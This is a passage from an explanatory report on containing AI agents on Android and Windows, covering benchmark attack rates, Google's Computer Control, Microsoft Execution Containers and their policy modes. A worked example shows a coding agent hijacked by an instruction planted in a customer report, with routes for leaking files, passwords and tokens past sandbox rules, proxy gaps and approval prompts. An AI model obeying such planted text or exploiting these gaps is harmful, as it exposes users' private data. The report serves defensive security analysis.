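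*MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark of six models, found higher rates. Attacks succeeded at least partly in 66.9% of the scored runs with Gemini 3 Pro, a general model, and in 44.3% with GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, a smaller model specialised in operating screens. These rates exclude failed runs (36 for GUI-Owl and 12 for Gemini), and counting them as failed attacks would widen the gap. A more capable agent may also be better at carrying out an attacker's task.

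These rates come from deliberate attacks in test environments, and newer models may resist them better. But *MobileProbe* (2026) points out that planted e-mails, deceptive dialogs and hostile notifications require no more than the default permissions of an ordinary Android app.

### What Google and Apple allow

Google gives its own assistant two of the three methods. Gemini uses a direct connection to an app if there is one, and otherwise operates the app's screens. For the screens it relies on a framework that Google's *Android Computer Control* describes:

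1. An assistant that came preloaded on the phone, and that holds a special system permission, requests a session for up to six named apps. Android allows only one session at a time.
2. Android asks the user whether the assistant may operate those apps.
3. The apps run on a virtual display in the background, where the assistant takes screenshots and simulates taps and typing.
4. The assistant can hand control back, for example to confirm a payment, and the user can take over whenever she wants.

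An earlier Google prototype used screen recording and accessibility services instead. According to Android Authority, it occupied the whole phone while it worked, and a notification or call could disrupt it. The virtual display solves that problem and should also make invisible windows and sudden pop-ups harder to use in attacks, because those normally appear on the main screen. However, none of the agents in *Mind the Gap* used this framework.

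Gemini can operate only the apps on a list that Google sends to the phone. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found 114 apps on the list on 12 November, plus 20 test entries on an experimental version of Android. Each entry includes the app's signing certificate, so a fake app can't pass as a listed one by copying its package name. When Siddiqui used Gemini to order food through the Indian delivery app Zomato, it filled the cart and left the payment to him. Gemini can't operate Zomato's rival Swiggy, which isn't on the list.

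The list is stricter than ByteDance's, which excludes only apps whose developers have refused, but it doesn't give developers much more say. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* states that developers control AppFunctions, while the preloaded assistant is in control when it operates an app's screens.

According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Gemini may ask the user to take over for passwords, payment details, sign-ins, new accounts and the final step of a purchase. It "aims to" ask for confirmation before it sends a message or changes a delivery address. The feature is unavailable to people under 18 and to work, school and supervised accounts. Android 17 also blocks automation inside work profiles, the separate area that employers manage, according to Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17*.

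The same help page warns that text in an app or an e-mail could trick Gemini into placing an order, changing an address or sending messages. It describes monitoring the task as the most important protection and says users are responsible for whatever Gemini does, including unexpected purchases. But the feature works in the background so that people can do something else, which makes monitoring impractical. The limit on which apps Gemini can operate probably protects users better, since an agent confined to a pizza app can't read their e-mail.

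Agents from other companies get much less access. Android lets an ordinary app call only its own AppFunctions and reserves other apps' functions for authorised system assistants. Computer Control is open only to preloaded assistants. Other companies' agents are left with accessibility services, which expose far more than one declared function or a session with six apps. Google's restrictions keep untested agents away from powerful tools, but may also push them towards the broadest permission on the phone. The restrictions also give Google and the phone makers a commercial advantage, and critics made a similar point about ByteDance's arrangement with ZTE.

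Google is at least making agents easier to monitor. *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, August 2026) describes a new settings page in a test version of Android for tracking agents, including those from other companies. In *Android’s Agentic Future*, Google promises a history of which assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used.

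iOS doesn't traditionally let an ordinary app press buttons in another one, so a third-party agent on an iPhone has no close equivalent of the accessibility route on Android. It relies mainly on its own features and on web services the user connects. Siri can run actions that developers declare through App Intents, and a developer can require the user to confirm an action or unlock the phone first.

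### Running the model on the phone

Most phone agents send screenshots or text to a model on a server. In a video that spread widely in China, a Doubao phone user found a bank balance visible on other devices signed in to the same Doubao account. With Google's Gemini, trained reviewers also look at screenshots if the user has left a setting called Keep Activity on, according to a notice in a February 2026 test version reported in Android Authority's *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps*.

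Jiang Yuchen, who leads smart product development at OPPO, a rival phone maker, told Kenh14 that the only solution to the privacy problem was to store and process everything on the device, which would reduce battery life. This would keep the screenshots away from the provider's servers and staff, but the agent could still press the same buttons.

An agent whose model runs entirely on the phone can still leak data through other apps. If it reads a review that contains a planted instruction and is allowed to use the messaging app, it can open a chat and send the user's address to the attacker over that app's network connection, even if the model has none of its own.

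Android separates running a language model from operating apps. AOSP Books, an unofficial guide to the system's source code, describes one component that runs language models on the phone in an isolated sandbox and another, Computer Control, that gives agents a display to operate. The sandbox restricts the process that runs the model, but a program outside the sandbox carries out the taps the model produces.

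A local model may be easier or harder to fool than one on a server. *MIRAGE* attributes its results to screen-operating agents in general, not to one way of deploying them. OpenClaw resisted more attacks with GPT-5.5 than with an open-weight model, but in *MobileWorldSafety* the smaller specialised model did better than Gemini. The list of permitted apps, the permissions and the handover at payment limit what a hijacked agent can do, and they work the same way wherever the model runs.

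## Operating-system containment: Windows agent accounts and execution containers

Phones isolate apps from one another by default, but Windows mostly doesn't, so limiting an agent on Windows means building a boundary that most desktop programs don't have.

Microsoft's main attempt at containment is Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which became generally available on 7 October 2026. A developer lists the files and network destinations that an agent needs, and Windows is supposed to refuse everything else. The company's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), gives the reasoning: "An agent cannot be its own security authority." But the protection is only as good as the developer's list, which is hard to write when nobody knows in advance what the agent will have to do.

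### From a separate session to containers

Microsoft began with tool servers. According to its *Preparing for what's next* (2025), it set out principles for securing MCP at its Build conference in 2025 and added four principles for agents that October, in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025).

Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes the first design, agent workspace, as a separate Windows session reserved for agents. Each session has its own desktop, clipboard and running programs, so an agent in its own session can't type into the owner's windows or read her clipboard. While agent workspace was in private preview, Microsoft also previewed a registry of tool servers on the device, with a layer between agents and those servers to handle consent, logging and containment.

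A separate session suits an agent that works alone for hours but is clumsier for a coding agent, which runs many short commands on files the developer has open. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced MXC as an early preview that could serve both kinds of agent. Developers write one policy, and MXC applies it through a lighter or heavier form of isolation.

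### Four kinds of container

| Container | What separates the agent from the user | Intended use | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | a restricted identity within the user's own session | short commands, generated code | Windows 11, macOS, Linux |
| Session | its own Windows account, desktop and clipboard | long jobs, graphical programs | Windows 11 |
| Linux subsystem | a Linux environment running on Windows | Linux programming tools | Windows 11 |
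| Micro-VM | a small virtual machine | riskier code | experimental |

Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, read the source code of the June preview and described how each type worked. On Windows, the process container could use AppContainer, an existing mechanism for programs with restricted rights:

1. MXC creates an identity for the container, which starts with almost no access.
2. It adds what the policy allows, such as internet access or the right to read a folder.
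3. It creates the program in a suspended state and attaches the remaining restrictions, for example on the clipboard.
4. Only then does it let the program run, so the program never has an unrestricted moment.

MXC also gave the program a fresh set of environment variables, so by default it did not inherit the user's API keys, which coding agents tend to pass to every command they start. A harness can still pass a key explicitly.

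Holmwood expected Microsoft to replace most of these steps with a newer Windows function that applies the whole policy in one call. That seems to have happened, at least for GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, whose sandbox now requires a Windows version with that function.

With the session container, Windows instead creates an account for the agent, shares the requested folders with it, runs the program and later removes the account. The agent doesn't inherit the owner's file access, so each folder has to be shared explicitly. Holmwood could not tell from the code exactly what rights the new account had, because they depended on a Windows component that Microsoft had not yet released.

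Sharing a folder also gave the agent access to everything below it, so a developer who shared a whole drive to save time would have given the agent nearly everything on it. Microsoft had added an emergency filter that dropped requests for drives and important system folders. The filter compared the text of the paths, and according to its comments, some alternative spellings would get past it.

Containers in the Linux subsystem let an agent use compilers and other tools made for Linux. They still need access to the user's Windows files if the project is stored among them, and Microsoft (2026) reports doubling the speed of that access. The subsystem therefore isolates programs more than it isolates data.

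A process container shares the Windows kernel with everything else on the computer, so a kernel flaw could let a program escape. A micro-VM puts a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, between the agent's code and the rest of the computer. Microsoft justifies the extra layer by citing research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a page of personal notes on the project, lists a start-up time of about 100 milliseconds and memory use of about 100 MB for one version of the micro-VM. If those figures hold in practice, speed is a weak reason to avoid the stronger isolation of a micro-VM.

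### The policy and its three modes

The developer writes the policy in JSON, specifying which file paths a program may read or change, its network access, and its use of the clipboard, display and graphical interface. MXC translates the policy into the controls that the chosen container supports, and the agent can't change the policy while running. This meets Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof, provided that the agent can't escape the container.

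Clubic describes three modes, intended to help developers find out what an agent needs:

- **Enforcement** blocks any operation that the policy doesn't allow.
- **Learning** blocks the same operations and also records each refused attempt in a report.
- **Permissive** lets the operations through and records them. Windows' other protections still apply.

The reports are available only for process containers on Windows.

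Learning mode is the safer way to develop a policy, but it can be slow. If an agent needs ten files and can't open the first, it may never try the other nine, so the developer has to fix one entry and run the job again to find the next. Permissive mode can find all ten in one run, but the policy doesn't contain the agent during that run. MXC also has an audit option that records what a program uses and writes a policy from that. According to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, this option switches the sandbox off, and the project's instructions warn developers never to use it on untrusted code.

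That warning is hard to follow with an agent, because a developer may trust the program completely and still have no control over the text it reads during the recorded run. If a planted instruction leads the agent to open a private folder, the record will list that folder among the things the agent used. Unless someone notices that the entry doesn't belong there, the new policy will permit the theft of the folder's contents.

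### Which agents use it, and what Microsoft postponed

Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Nvidia's OpenShell support MXC, according to Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026), which lists Anthropic among the developers expected to add support. OpenShell is a package for running always-on agents in isolation. In June, Microsoft said that OpenClaw's gateway could run on Windows inside MXC, which would partly address the criticism that OpenClaw leaves its sandbox off.

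An agent that supports containment may still run without it. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* states that sandboxing in the Copilot app is off by default unless a company requires it. In the command-line version, the user has to turn it on with a command, and it then stays on for later sessions.

Microsoft postponed the features that would help companies supervise agents. Its identity service, Entra, will "soon" help distinguish an agent's activity from its user's, and Agent 365, a product for managing agents, will extend to agents on the device. Administrators will also be able to set their own limits through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, regardless of what the developer's policy allows.

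The delay matters for investigating incidents because a session container has its own account, which lets Windows attribute what happens inside it to the agent. A process container, however, runs within the user's session. With either container, an online service that the agent reaches with the user's login may record only the user's presence, as in the BragJack attacks.

Home users will gain little from the postponed controls, because nobody administers their laptops. They depend on whatever policy the agent's developer ships.

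### How strong is the boundary?

When Microsoft published the preview, it warned that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently" and that some of the policies its software generated were too permissive. The company removed the warning on 6 October, the day before the stable release.

*Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* points out that no container changed on the day the warning disappeared, and advises readers to keep treating MXC as a guardrail against accidents. This caution is sensible but slightly hard on Microsoft, because the product had improved since June. For example, Windows can now enforce a rule denying access to a particular path, which the preview couldn't do.

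There is little outside evidence on whether the isolation holds. Holmwood set out only to explain how it was built. On the discussion site Hacker News, one commenter claimed to have escaped from a container but gave no evidence when asked. Others distrusted the code because of its size. One counted about 350,000 lines, and another replied that at least half were comments or tests, but even half would be a lot to verify.

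Windows compares less favourably with macOS and Linux than one might expect. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* explains that MXC uses existing mechanisms on those systems, Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic uses the same two for Claude Code's sandbox, so MXC mainly saves developers from configuring each system separately. Holmwood adds that Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs its agent inside a full Linux virtual machine, which is closer to MXC's experimental type than to its default.

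The operating systems differ most in how they restrict network destinations. Copilot's sandbox applies its rules through a proxy, a program that relays connections. On macOS and Linux, every connection has to go through the proxy. GitHub warns that on Windows the sandbox relies on programs to respect the proxy settings, so a program that ignores them can connect directly to a forbidden host. The Windows check therefore fails Anderson's requirement to cover every access.

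Host rules on Windows also require the user to turn on local network access, which is off by default in the command-line version. That setting lets sandboxed programs reach other machines on the private network. So a user who adds host rules to make the sandbox stricter may expose her home file server to any sandboxed program that ignores the proxy.

macOS has a gap of its own. MXC's macOS container can't filter by host name, and Simon Willison complained about this on Hacker News, noting that Anthropic's sandbox software manages it on the same foundations. Copilot fills the gap with its proxy, but a developer who uses MXC alone has to supply one.

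### A website and a private document

Microsoft's announcement gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. The agent can edit the site's files, and it can read but not change the production server's configuration. Without this boundary, the agent might change the configuration to finish faster, which could break the live site.

Suppose that the website belongs to a small shop, and that the agent also meets an attacker. The owner asks it to fix the problems that customers have reported. One report contains an instruction to find the shop's lease in her Documents folder and send it to an outside address. Her policy looks like this:

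| Resource | Agent's access |
|---|---|
| Website folder | read and change |
| Server configuration | read |
| Programming tools | read and run |
| Code-hosting site and the shop's web host | connect |
| Everything else | none |

If the whole agent runs in the container and the container works as intended, the attack goes as follows:

1. The agent reads the customer's report, hostile instruction included. The container allows this because reading reports is part of the job.
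2. The model produces a call to open the lease. Windows refuses, since the policy doesn't include the Documents folder.
3. The model tries again with a shell command or a Python script. Windows refuses again, because the restriction applies to every program in the container. Gemini CLI's path check would have missed this attempt.
4. The model tries to contact the outside address. The container blocks the connection, unless the program avoids the proxy on Windows.

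The lease stays private, even though the model was completely deceived.

But this result depends on the whole agent running inside the container. Developers may choose to contain only the generated code or individual tools. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an agent that runs in the user's session, while its tool calls and code can run inside containers. If the harness's own file tool stayed outside, step 2 would succeed. The agent could then write a copy of the lease into the website folder, which the container is allowed to read.

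A better-informed attacker would use what the policy permits and leave the lease alone. The server configuration may contain a database password. The agent is allowed to read the configuration and change the website, so it could put the password on a public page. Both steps comply with the policy, and the only network connection goes to the shop's own web host.

Data could also leave through the code-hosting site, where millions of people have accounts, because a rule that allows the host doesn't restrict which account receives the data. Anthropic's proxy checks only the host's name and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it couldn't distinguish the shop's repository from the attacker's.

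The attacker may want to alter the website rather than steal anything. Replacing the bank account number on the shop's payment page, for example, requires only permission to edit the website, which the agent needs for its job. The attacker could also have the agent add harmful code to the project. The container would restrict that code while the agent ran it, but the owner may later run it herself, outside the container and with all her rights.

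### Writing a policy for an open-ended task

The shop's policy was easy to write because the example listed what the agent needed. An instruction like "Fix the problems that customers have reported" doesn't include such a list. One problem may require downloading a new image library from a package registry, another reading an old backup, and a third making a test purchase through the payment provider. The owner could have written the right policy only after the agent had found out what was wrong.

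A policy that covers most of what an agent needs can still block many of its jobs. Suppose a job needs 20 separate files, programs and network hosts, and the policy has a 98% chance of covering each one, independently of the others. The chance that it covers all 20 is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about one job in three would stop on something the agent legitimately needed. The owner would see an assistant that keeps failing, and the obvious fix would be to broaden the policy.

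Huang and colleagues' measurements suggest that much tighter limits are possible, but jobs such as installing packages are hard to predict. A policy can deny access to most of the computer, but the last few items can still be difficult to decide.

Copilot's defaults show how developers handle this. According to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, a sandboxed command can write to the current working folder and temporary folders, but it can't read the whole home directory. That alone would keep the lease safe. But sandboxed commands can also connect to any internet host until the user adds a restriction. They can read the settings of programming tools, including the login tokens that package managers store there, because installations would otherwise fail.

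Each of these defaults is reasonable on its own, but together they can meet Willison's three conditions for data theft inside the sandbox: a private token, text from strangers and a way to send data out. The Nx attackers needed only a token of this kind to publish their packages. Users can turn off access to the tokens, but they then have to manually grant whatever their tools still need.

GitHub handles some other credentials better. The sandboxed program receives a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real login only in encrypted requests to approved destinations, so the agent can use the login without reading it. For Git, the program that records and uploads changes to code, the real login works only for its original repository, so it is close to Hardy's capability.

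The token for GitHub's command-line program has a wider scope. The proxy supplies it to three GitHub addresses, where the user's account can do a great deal. A sandboxed agent with the default settings could presumably use the program as the Nx malware did, to create a public repository and upload any file the agent is allowed to read. The placeholder would keep the token secret, but the attacker wouldn't need to see the token to upload the files.

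By default, Copilot can ask the user to approve another attempt with fewer restrictions when the policy blocks something. On Windows, one approval may allow the command to run first with relaxed file restrictions and then, if that fails, completely outside the sandbox, where it no longer receives placeholders and can read real secrets. The user can also turn off the sandbox for the rest of the session from the same prompt.

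This arrangement brings back the approval prompt that containment was meant to replace. The agent makes the request just after failing at the user's own task and offers to try again, so the user has more reason to approve than Anthropic's testers had. Companies can forbid these exceptions, but their employees then have to work without the blocked commands.

One Hacker News commenter asked for a sandbox that starts with minimal access and collects blocked requests on a dashboard while the agent carries on with other work. The user could then review ten requests together when she has time. She might notice that nine concern the website and one concerns her lease, which is harder to see when the requests arrive one at a time. The dashboard would help less with a job that can't continue past the first blocked file.

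An agent could also write its own policy at the start of each task, since it can best predict what it will need. It should do this before it reads any untrusted text, or an attacker could influence the policy. But in the shop's case, the agent would have to read untrusted text first, because the customers' reports describe the work. Chrome's lists of permitted origins raise the same problem.

Least privilege is therefore easiest to apply to narrow, repeated jobs. The owner could let one agent read customers' reports and list the faults, with no access to her files. She would check the list and give it to a second agent, which could edit the site but never see the reports. Each policy would be short, and a malicious instruction in a report could reach the second agent only if she missed it when checking the list. However, she would have to check the list and pass it on herself every time.
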